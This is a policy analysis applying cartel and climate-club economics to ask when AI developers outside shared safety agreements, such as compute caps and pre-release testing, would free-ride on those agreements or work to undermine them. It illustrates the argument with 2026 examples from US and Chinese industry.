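# Incentives of non-signatory AI developers to undermine shared safety agreements

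## Safety agreements between AI developers and who stays outside them

In a safety agreement between AI developers, several developers, or the governments that regulate them, accept the same restraint so that none of them has to accept it alone. The restraint can be a limit on computing power, a slower pace of work, or outside testing of models before release. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen trail the American models modestly and cost far less, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

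AI developers have a reason to act together on safety because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that do not. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An agreement relieves only the pressure that comes from its members. An outsider, or non-signatory, is a developer that an agreement could bind but that has not joined, and each capable outsider still puts some competitive pressure on the members.

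### What a compute agreement requires

A compute agreement limits the computing power that developers use to train or improve AI models, or at least makes that use visible to others. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Capability tends to rise with this number. The chips that do the arithmetic are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them. Most proposals for international agreements therefore start from a compute threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023.

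The thresholds in that review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range, and the consequences of crossing them also differ. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no upper limit on training compute. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise a threshold as often as every couple of months.

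Members then have to prove that they are keeping to the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments that distrust each other could check this. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Each data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and a verifier repeats some of those jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The member passes if the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspections could begin at once, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods to need years of research. They also warn that a developer can spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres. An agreement among only the largest companies would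 not cover these smaller sites, and several of them together could carry out a training run that the agreement forbids its members.

Some proposals restrict how developers use their computing power without limiting the total. Their aim is pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than a developer could. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a developer log every hour of chip time by purpose. About every two weeks, the developer would publish the share used to make its models more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figure. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, a cut of about 70%, while 51% of the chips serve customers. No company has yet adopted the proposal as a shared rule.

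A member of such a scheme mainly gives up speed. It keeps its chips and can earn money with them, so restraint need not be ruinous as long as customers still want its existing models. But an outsider that keeps improving its models can take those customers away. Members also give up some secrecy, because the log points to the code and datasets behind each research job, and an auditor who can check it thoroughly can learn a good deal about how the company works. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not hold up against companies under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

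### What an evaluation agreement requires

Under an evaluation agreement, developers test their models for dangerous properties, often with outside assessors, and act on the results. These properties include the ability to hack, deceive, help people acquire weapons, or carry out AI research.

Some AI developers already have safety agreements with governments. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let officials examine models before and after public release, and developers may hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, according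 to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

How much testing slows a developer depends on how long the assessors may keep a model and what they can do if they dislike what they find. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework. An earlier draft gave the government access for 90 days before release. After lobbying by industry figures and some of Trump's own advisers, the final text allowed "up to" 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, one of those advisers, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. The order also rules out compulsory licences and covers only models that qualify on a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking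 30-day government access to frontier models*. A developer whose model tests badly therefore still decides whether to release it, because the framework leaves out the duty to act on test results, which would burden members most.

In an essay of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that Congress consider far more demanding measures, namely a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and government power to block training or release. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, describes the plan. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside each company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on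 safety* (2026).

Sacks described the requirements in Amodei's plan as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. His objection is reasonable for an agreement that covers every model, but much weaker for one limited to frontier models. The executive order's benchmark would not cover most small models.

Evaluation results are easier to dispute than chip counts. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's score, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that testing cannot certify a system as safe, so a developer can contest an unwelcome result. But an evaluation agreement may delay a member whose models pass by only a few weeks, whereas a strict compute agreement slows every member all the time. Outsiders therefore gain ground for as long as a compute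 agreement lasts, while under an evaluation agreement they gain mostly when a member's model is waiting to be tested or fails.

### Companies, states and overlapping membership

Safety agreements may be between companies, between states, or between a state and companies. Companies can move fastest. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to an OpenAI executive cited in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

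Agreements between competitors raise antitrust problems, however. That same month, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their public endorsements of a slowdown amounted to an illegal deal. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Anthropic has since done so, delaying the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them.

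In agreements between states, governments sign and then bind the companies on their territory through national law. A developer stays outside if its government does, and it can come under rules it dislikes if its government joins. Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest of the possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries. He ranks testing before release as harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves as harder still.

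Washington and Beijing have not got far up that scale. After Trump met Xi Jinping in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

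With this many arrangements, a developer can be outside one and bound by another. Microsoft's chief executive attended the September White House meeting where six companies signed a safety accord, but Microsoft did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft still has its testing agreement with CAISI. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five developers that The Decoder listed as having testing agreements. A missing signature is also weak evidence of motive. Two months after the meeting, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation."

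Four arrangements, or beginnings of arrangements, stand out at the end of 2026:

- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that a developer can follow to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, which binds it whether or not it signs.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.
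- The calls to pace the frontier are Amodei's essays of September and November and the statements of support from rival companies, which by early December had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement", in the words of the report that Ya Libnan reprinted.
- The US–China dialogue is a channel in which the two governments "exchange views on risks and benefits", to use the wording that ChinaTechNews reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

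None of the four limits computing power, and no agreement to limit it appeared in news coverage between October and early December 2026. Non-signatories to a compute agreement are hypothetical for now, so any account of how they would behave has to rely on theory and on what has happened in other fields.

### The outsider's three choices

An outsider can join, stay out and leave the agreement alone, or stay out and weaken it.

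A developer that joins an agreement gives up some speed, money and secrecy. It benefits in return if the other members hold back more than they would have had it stayed out. It may also get a say in the rules. The six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, which could one day become law. Access to markets can matter too. The Decoder pointed out that compulsory testing by a US agency could shut Chinese models out of the American market, and a developer in that position might join an agreement it did not like.

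A developer that neither joins the agreement nor undermines it may well be a free rider, meaning that it benefits from the members' restraint and so wants the agreement to survive but prefers not to join. It can win customers while the members hold back. If their restraint makes a disaster less likely, it also benefits from the lower risk without giving anything up.

A spoiler is a party that would benefit if the agreement failed and acts to make it fail. A developer that would welcome failure but does nothing to cause it is not a spoiler. Members can also be spoilers, for instance by signing the agreement and then working to make its rules meaningless.

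A developer outside a safety agreement can weaken it without breaking any rule. It can lobby for softer terms, hire away members' staff, or offer customers the capabilities that members are holding back. It can also release an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. No later agreement can reliably recall the copies. Through distillation, the developer can train its own model on the outputs of a member's model, usually a stronger one, and so gain part of what the member's research achieved without doing the research.

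Several of these actions are ordinary business conduct, and a developer may take them without considering the agreement, but they affect the members either way. A free rider that grows fast enough can lead the members to abandon the restraint it benefits from, so an outsider can undermine an agreement it would have preferred to see continue. An outsider's intentions are hard to observe. It is easier to estimate whether it would gain from the agreement's failure, and by how much, based on how far behind it is, what it sells, and what the members would do without the agreement.

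## When an outsider wants an agreement to survive and when it wants it to fail

An outsider that does better by staying out of an agreement than by joining it often still wants the agreement to last, because it can lose money if the agreement collapses. Whether it wants the agreement to survive depends on how staying out compares with having no agreement at all.

Economists worked through both comparisons for cartels and environmental treaties in the 1980s and 1990s. In their simplest models, every outsider wants the agreement to survive. An outsider becomes a spoiler only when it loses something it would have had without the agreement.

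### Internal and external stability

The usual test of whether an agreement will hold comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), a study of cartels. It models an industry of n identical firms, k of which form a cartel. The cartel sets the price that maximizes its members' joint profit, knowing how the other firms will respond. The others take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. M(k) is the profit of each member and O(k) the profit of each outsider when the cartel has k members.

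- The cartel is internally stable if O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a cartel with one firm fewer, and it must not earn more there.
- The cartel is externally stable if M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). An outsider that joins becomes a member of a cartel with one firm more, and it must not earn more there.

Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, because members sell less to keep the price high, while outsiders get the same price without selling less. The economist George Stigler described this problem in 1950, in a passage that d'Aspremont and colleagues quote. He wrote that anyone who tries to organise a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

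A member does not necessarily gain by leaving, even though outsiders earn more than members. Its departure shrinks the cartel and lowers the price, so it earns less than the outsiders were earning before. For this reason, some cartel is always stable when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a single firm and lets others join one at a time until the next one would lose by joining. In the paper's worked example, joining stops at three firms, however large the industry. If the industry has five firms, the formulas give each of the three members 0.137, and a member that left would earn 0.136. Each of the two outsiders earns 0.151 and would earn 0.149 by joining. These margins are little more than one percent, so a modest change in costs could lead a firm to join or leave.

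No cartel is stable if there are infinitely many firms, each too small to affect the price. An AI agreement has an advantage because there are few frontier developers. If one of five or six leaves, the rest have reason to respond, and a developer thinking of leaving should expect them to.

Outsiders want the cartel to last if O(k) exceeds the profit each firm would earn without any cartel. Neither condition determines whether it does. In the five-firm version, outsiders earn 0.151 with the cartel and would earn 0.125 without it, so they would lose about a sixth of their profit if it broke up.

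### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

No court can hold a state to a treaty it wants to leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties can achieve when every member has to find it worthwhile to stay. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out a model from Barrett's 1992 working paper of the same title.

The assumptions are strict. All countries are identical, and each chooses once how far to cut its pollution. Each country benefits from the total cut, Q, but pays only for its own cut, q, so its net benefit is ωQ − cq²/2, where ω and c are positive constants. Each outsider maximises its own net benefit, while members maximise the sum of theirs. Nobody pays countries to join or penalises them for staying out.

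An outsider then cuts its pollution by ω/c, and a member of a treaty with k countries cuts k times as much. The other members all cut more when a country joins, which rewards it, and cut less when a country leaves, which punishes it. Both responses are credible because the members are only doing what suits them best.

However, the reward soon becomes too small to attract another member. In the chapter's example, each of ten countries has a net benefit of 3,800 without a treaty. With a treaty of three, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get only 5,600, so it stays out. The treaty of three raises the total for all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty secures about 12% of the possible gain.

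The stable treaty has three members only under certain assumptions about costs and benefits. Under others, it can have any number from none to all. But when there are many countries, most join a treaty only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. Barrett's 1994 article adds a second model, in which countries face the same choice repeatedly and may renegotiate. This model also implies that treaties do little when many countries share the resource.

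The assumption of identical parties matters most for AI. A treaty among three of ten identical countries leaves out 70% of the pollution, whereas the three largest developers might account for most frontier training. A three-member agreement could therefore achieve more in AI than in Barrett's model. Outsiders in the model also have reason to want the treaty to survive. If the treaty of three collapsed, each outsider would lose 2,400, three times the 800 that each member would lose.

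### Five firms and one outsider

Members gain at least something in both of these models, but *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that they can also lose. The paper uses a model of competition that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other firms' quantities as given, and the price depends on the total quantity sold.

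When some firms combine and cut their joint output, the price rises. The combined firms would gain if outsiders kept selling the same amount, but the higher price leads outsiders to sell more. This brings the price part of the way back down, and the resulting loss can exceed the initial gain. The working-paper version of *Losses from Merger* (1980) assumes identical firms, constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve. Under those assumptions, a group with less than 80% of the firms always loses by combining.

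With five firms, a group of exactly 80% breaks even. If the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, each firm sells 1/6 without an agreement, at a price of 1/6, and earns 1/36, or 0.028. If four of them act as one, the market has two independent sellers, and each sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3. The outsider earns 1/9, or 0.111. The four members share another 1/9, so each earns 1/36, the same as before. The members have halved their joint output, the outsider has doubled its own, and the entire gain has gone to the outsider. If the fifth firm also joins, they sell a total of 1/2 at a price of 1/2, and each earns 1/20, or 0.050.

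| Firms in the agreement | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.050 | – |

None of these agreements is internally stable. At every size a member would earn more by leaving, and the gain is largest when all five belong, where the first to leave would go from 0.050 to 0.111. Every outsider in the table earns more than 0.028, so every outsider is a free rider. The outsider facing four members would lose three quarters of its profit if they gave up the agreement, while the members would lose nothing. Because the members have so little reason to stay, a far-sighted outsider might even reduce its own sales slightly to keep the agreement going. The model rules this out because each firm treats the others' quantities as fixed.

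The members do better if they can commit to an output before the outsider chooses its own. Salant and colleagues note that a group never loses by combining if it anticipates the outsiders' response. In the example, the four members would then sell 1/2 between them instead of 1/3 and earn 0.031 each, while the outsider would earn 0.063. The members gain a little by restricting their output less, and the outsider gains much less than before. Developers drafting a safety agreement that covers only some of them have the same reason to prefer mild restraint, provided it is still enough for safety.

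An outsider may also want others to show restraint in things other than output. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of a race to AGI (AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking) seem to have in mind. A country that races while its rival holds back scores 4, and each scores 2 if both race. Only the order of the numbers matters. The paper rejects the view behind these payoffs, but even someone who accepts it should want a rival's restraint to last.

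### Penalties and the outsider that prefers failure

Suppose the four members impose a penalty, p, on the fifth firm for staying out, perhaps by closing a market to it. Assume the penalty is a fixed sum that doesn't change any firm's output. The fifth firm earns 0.111 − p outside the agreement, 0.050 if it joins, and 0.028 if the agreement fails. It therefore earns more by joining than by staying out once the penalty exceeds 0.061, and above 0.083 it would also earn more if the agreement failed than it does by staying out.

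| Penalty | Profit outside | If the firm can join | If the members bar it from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.081 | Stays out and wants the agreement to survive | Wants the agreement to survive |
| 0.07 | 0.041 | Joins | Still wants the agreement to survive |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | Joins | Wants the agreement to fail |

If joining is open and free, no penalty gives this firm a reason to undermine the agreement. It joins before the penalty is high enough to make it prefer failure, and as a member it earns more than it would without the agreement. A firm that cannot join does prefer failure at a penalty of 0.10, because failure would raise its profit from 0.011 to 0.028. It would therefore spend up to 0.017 to make the agreement fail. If lobbying or sabotage costs more than that, the firm still prefers failure but does not try to cause it.

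The firm may also be able to join, but only at a high compliance cost. If that cost exceeds 0.022, the firm earns less as a member than it would without the agreement. A penalty above 0.083 for staying outside then makes the agreement's failure the best of the firm's three outcomes. With a compliance cost of 0.03 and a penalty of 0.10, for example, the firm would earn 0.020 inside the agreement and 0.011 outside it, so the penalty leads it to sign. But it would earn 0.028 if the agreement failed, which gives it a motive to weaken the agreement from within.

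Both situations could easily arise in AI. A developer may be unable to join because its government has not signed or because the members cannot inspect its data centres. The fixed costs of compliance, which Sacks objected to, also burden a small developer more than a large one. A penalty that persuades a large developer to join could therefore turn a small one into a spoiler, even if the same rules apply to both.

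### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) contains the best-known calculation with real economies. Members of the proposed club commit to a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could gain by changing their membership, which is stricter than testing one region at a time.

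In Nordhaus's model, no region joins the agreement without a tariff. When he started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no tariff, cooperation collapsed every time. But at a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brings in every region. At $50 a ton, a tariff of 5% secures more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region.

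Nordhaus's figures for the United States show both of the outsider's comparisons. They assume that all other high-income countries are members and the carbon price is $25, and they measure gains and losses against a world in which nobody cuts emissions. With no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it is a free rider. With a 4% tariff, it gains $35.5 billion by joining and loses $8.6 billion by staying out. If the club excluded the United States and imposed that tariff, the country would be worse off than if nobody cut emissions, and would have good reason to want the club gone. Since it is allowed to join, it does better by joining.

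The high carbon prices fail because they make joining far more expensive, while the tariff does no more harm than before. For the same reason, an AI agreement that cuts deeply into training would need a much heavier penalty than one that only delays releases by a few weeks.

In 69 cases, or 12% of the combinations of region and tariff regime, a region ends up worse off than without cooperation whether or not it joins the club. Most of these losses fall on South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies emit so much carbon that both compliance and tariffs are costly. Of the regions in the study, these two come closest to having a reason to want the agreement to fail. Even so, every region would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club. This holds for non-members too, provided the tariff is not too high, because they benefit more from the members' emissions cuts than they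 lose in trade.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) later tested the club in a more detailed trade model, and their results support it but lower the expected benefit. In the model, every country complies and the club achieves between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on whether the EU founds it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China. An AI agreement enforced by restricting access to chips or customers would also depend on who founds it, because founders can only restrict access to the chips and customers they control.

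The most doubtful assumption in Nordhaus's study is that outsiders do not retaliate against the club's penalties. He proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. If outsiders do retaliate, a small club may lose more from the trade war than it gains from new members, so penalties are safer once the club is large. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation but warned that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate. A government whose AI developers lost access to chips would probably also look for something to withhold in return.

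Members could pay outsiders to join instead of penalising them. In the five-firm example, the fifth firm would want at least 0.061 to join, and the other four would together gain 0.089 if it did, which is enough to cover the payment. But each firm would then want to be the last to join. Nordhaus excludes payments for a related reason. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority, any two can vote themselves 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The next majority can undo that division, so no arrangement lasts.

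A less demanding form of membership would avoid some of these problems. Iverson (2024) proposed a climate club with a second tier, whose members escape the tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. In his calculation, only the United States and the EU form the first tier, but the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, which is still only a third of the ideal cut. An AI agreement could similarly offer small developers lighter audits, lowering their compliance costs below the level at which they would want the agreement to fail.

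Members can also offer a benefit that outsiders do not get. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a regulator matches AI companies that want to share chips, data or research. The regulator charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on safety research. A company joins if its share of the joint gain exceeds its share of the fee, and a company that cheats loses access to future deals. Most of these deals would not happen without the scheme, so an outsider misses a benefit but keeps what it had. This gives it less reason to want the scheme to fail than a tariff would. But the deals also speed up members' work, which could take customers from outsiders and add to the danger. Kapelko accepts that the scheme does harm if too much of the supposed safety research speeds up AI instead.

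### What an AI outsider gains from an agreement's survival

For an AI developer, four effects decide whether it is better off with an agreement it has not joined or with no agreement:

**Gain from survival = customers won from slower signatories + lower shared risk − lost diffusion − exclusion from chips and markets**

This sum is original to this report and keeps the effects separate. Each term is a difference from what would happen without the agreement. The outsider is a free rider if the sum is positive, and a spoiler if the sum is negative and the outsider can help bring down the agreement without giving up too much. In the five-firm example, the first term is 0.083, the exclusion term is the penalty, and the other two are zero.

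How many customers an outsider wins from signatories depends on how much the agreement slows them down and whether the outsider's models can do the same work. An outsider should win more customers under a compute agreement than under an evaluation agreement, because a compute agreement slows signatories for as long as it lasts, provided the outsider has enough chips to serve those customers.

An outsider benefits when an agreement lowers shared risk. This benefit can be large for the company's owners, because a sufficiently bad disaster would end every developer's business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes this assumption in its model of two competing AI firms. The benefit is smaller if the outsider's own models are the most likely source of the disaster, because the members' restraint doesn't reduce the risk from those models.

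A pause among the leading developers could eventually hurt an outsider that gets most of its progress by copying them. Diffusion is the progress a follower gets from the leader's work, through publications, copied methods, hired staff, theft or distillation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, and diffusion fades as the gap to the leader closes. An outsider far behind loses little at first, because it can keep learning from the models that members have already built. Later it misses the advances that the members would have made.

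**Exclusion from chips and markets.** Members or their governments may deny an outsider advanced chips, cloud services or customers. Only the losses caused by the agreement give the outsider a reason to want it to fail. If export controls would keep a developer from buying the best chips even without an agreement, a clause that repeats the ban leaves the developer no worse off. The developer might even gain from the agreement's survival if membership offered a way to get those chips.

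Membership has to be considered separately, as it was for the fifth firm, because an outsider may do better by joining than by staying out even when the sum is positive. If the sum is negative, the outsider may still choose not to attack the agreement if it can join on tolerable terms.

### Where the output example fits AI badly

Some proposals do resemble a limit on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a plan in which several developers use the same outside auditor. If one developer's model fails its tests, the others also pause certain research. The paper points out that this may work like a coordinated cut in output, because a failed test at one company restrains the others.

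If the members of a compute agreement move chips from research to serving customers, however, they may sell more and charge less even as their research slows. An outsider would then face tougher price competition in the first months of the agreement and would benefit only later, as the members' models aged. The outsider's first term could start out negative, which cannot happen in the five-firm example.

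AI models also differ from one another, whereas the five firms sell the same product. A customer who needs the most capable model will not switch to a much weaker one just because the stronger one has stopped improving. Posada studied cartels that sell differentiated products and found that outsiders do not necessarily get a free ride. The example therefore overstates what a developer far behind the leaders gains, and fits one just behind them much better.

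In the example, the fifth firm doubles its sales at no cost. A real developer would need more chips, power and data centres to double its service, and these may take years to obtain. Until then it takes fewer customers from the members, so they lose less by their restraint than the example suggests. Denying chips to an outsider protects the members by limiting its growth, but it is also the penalty most likely to turn the outsider against the agreement.

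The members of a safety agreement also care about more than profit. The four firms stop cooperating if they earn less than 0.028, but developers or governments may accept a loss in return for a lower risk of disaster. If they do, their agreement can survive with far less than 80% of the industry. It is hard to know in advance how much loss they will accept, and an outsider that misjudges this may destroy an agreement it was profiting from.

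The five firms choose their output once, and if the agreement ends they return to 0.028 each. AI developers, however, keep much of what they learned during the agreement, so an outsider that caught up stays caught up after the agreement fails. A member that leaves can also gain a lasting lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges an agreement's stability by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. That state gives up more by defecting when the agreement does more to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

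The five firms know all their payoffs, but AI developers have to guess at theirs, and the size of the shared risk is the most disputed of the four terms. If two outsiders each lose slightly more from exclusion and lost diffusion than they gain in customers, the one that fears a disaster may still want the agreement to last, while the one that dismisses the danger would want it to fail.

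## Which developers gain if an agreement fails

Whether an outsider would gain from an agreement's failure depends mostly on how it earns money and what it needs from the members. A company with its own chips and customers can profit from the members' restraint for years, while one that rents chips from the members' suppliers and trains on the outputs of the members' models may lose access to both under the agreement.

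### What the outsiders earn

Many of the capable developers outside the American arrangements are Chinese, and their AI businesses are small by American standards. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Two estimates support the figure. One, by the research institute Epoch AI, covers the same six companies, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (2026). The other, by the research firm Rhodium Group, adds the video company Kuaishou and totals $10.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Both use annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and both put OpenAI at about $40 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026)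 gives Rhodium's figures for the smaller companies.

| Annualised revenue, $ billion | Rhodium Group | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total for the six | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Share of OpenAI plus Anthropic | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The estimates agree on four of the six companies and on both American ones, so they probably share some sources. The ratio also goes out of date quickly, because Zhipu's revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to models through their clouds, which is only part of their AI revenue.

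The gap between China and the United States is smaller in spending than in revenue. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level. Investors pay for much of the difference. In the first eight months of 2026, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion), or about seven times their combined annualised revenue. They had raised 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Because investors at these valuations are paying for expected growth, exclusion can hurt a company long before it loses a sale.

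The results below come from applying the earlier sum to six kinds of outsider. The sum counts customers won, lower shared risk, lost diffusion and exclusion. A potential spoiler is an outsider that would be better off if the agreement failed, though it may be unable to cause that failure.

| Outsider | Under a compute agreement | Under an evaluation agreement | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
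| Close follower with its own chips | Free rider | Free rider with little to gain | Members control its chip supply, or large customers insist on tested models |
| Follower that relies on the leaders' models and rented chips | Free rider at first, then potential spoiler | Free rider, or joiner if it sells mostly abroad | Governments would close the rental market anyway |
| Company that gives its models away and earns elsewhere | Free rider | Potential spoiler if clouds may not host untested models | It starts to charge for its models |
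| New entrant | Free rider while below the threshold | Potential spoiler | Testing costs rise with company size |
| State-backed developer | Free rider | Outsider until its government joins | Its government signs, or stops covering its losses |
| Seller of chips or cloud capacity | Potential spoiler if the agreement caps total computing power | Likely joiner | The agreement restricts only how developers use chips |

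### Close followers with their own chips

A close follower with its own data centres gains more than any other developer from a compute agreement it has not joined. Meta or xAI would be in this position if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down without them. Such a developer's models can already do much of what the members' models do, and it has the chips to serve customers who switch. It also does its own research, so it loses relatively little when the leaders stop producing advances it can copy.

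*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a cooperative outcome with the same pattern. The leading firm pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, and the other firm develops at full speed until it catches up. The follower adds no danger while catching up, because the risk of disaster in the model depends only on the most capable system in existence. When the two firms are level, both pause, provided they are not too far ahead of safety research. A close follower could therefore free-ride for a while and then become willing to join, since any further advance would put its own business at risk.

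The follower's position is weaker if the members control its supplies. A company that owns its chips still has to buy the next generation, and a supplier bound by the agreement could refuse to sell. Like the fifth firm, the follower would then try to join, and would turn against the agreement if it couldn't.

The same company gains much less by staying out of an evaluation agreement. It saves the cost of outside testing and can release a model as soon as it is ready. If members must wait up to 30 days, the limit in Trump's executive order, their models reach customers up to a month later. But members keep working during the wait, so the outsider gains that month only once, however many models they release. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days would help outsiders more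 because it would hold up work on the next model, so the delays could add up.

The outsider must weigh this small advantage against the possible loss of customers who want certified models, such as banks and government agencies. Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, suggest that the best-paying customers do not choose mainly on price. Exame reports that Chinese models process 46.4% of the text on OpenRouter and Anthropic's models only 14.8%, yet Anthropic receives more than half of the money spent there. Whether these customers also care about certification is unknown. If they do, a close follower has good reason to join an evaluation agreement even if it stays out of a compute agreement.

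### Followers that rely on the leaders

A developer further behind may rely on the members for its chips and part of its progress. American rules forbid the sale of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Some of the progress comes from distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months.

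A serious compute agreement would threaten both. If data centres had to keep a register of the jobs they ran, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, their owners would have to report what tenants were doing and might have to turn some away. The follower would gain less from distillation as it closed the gap.

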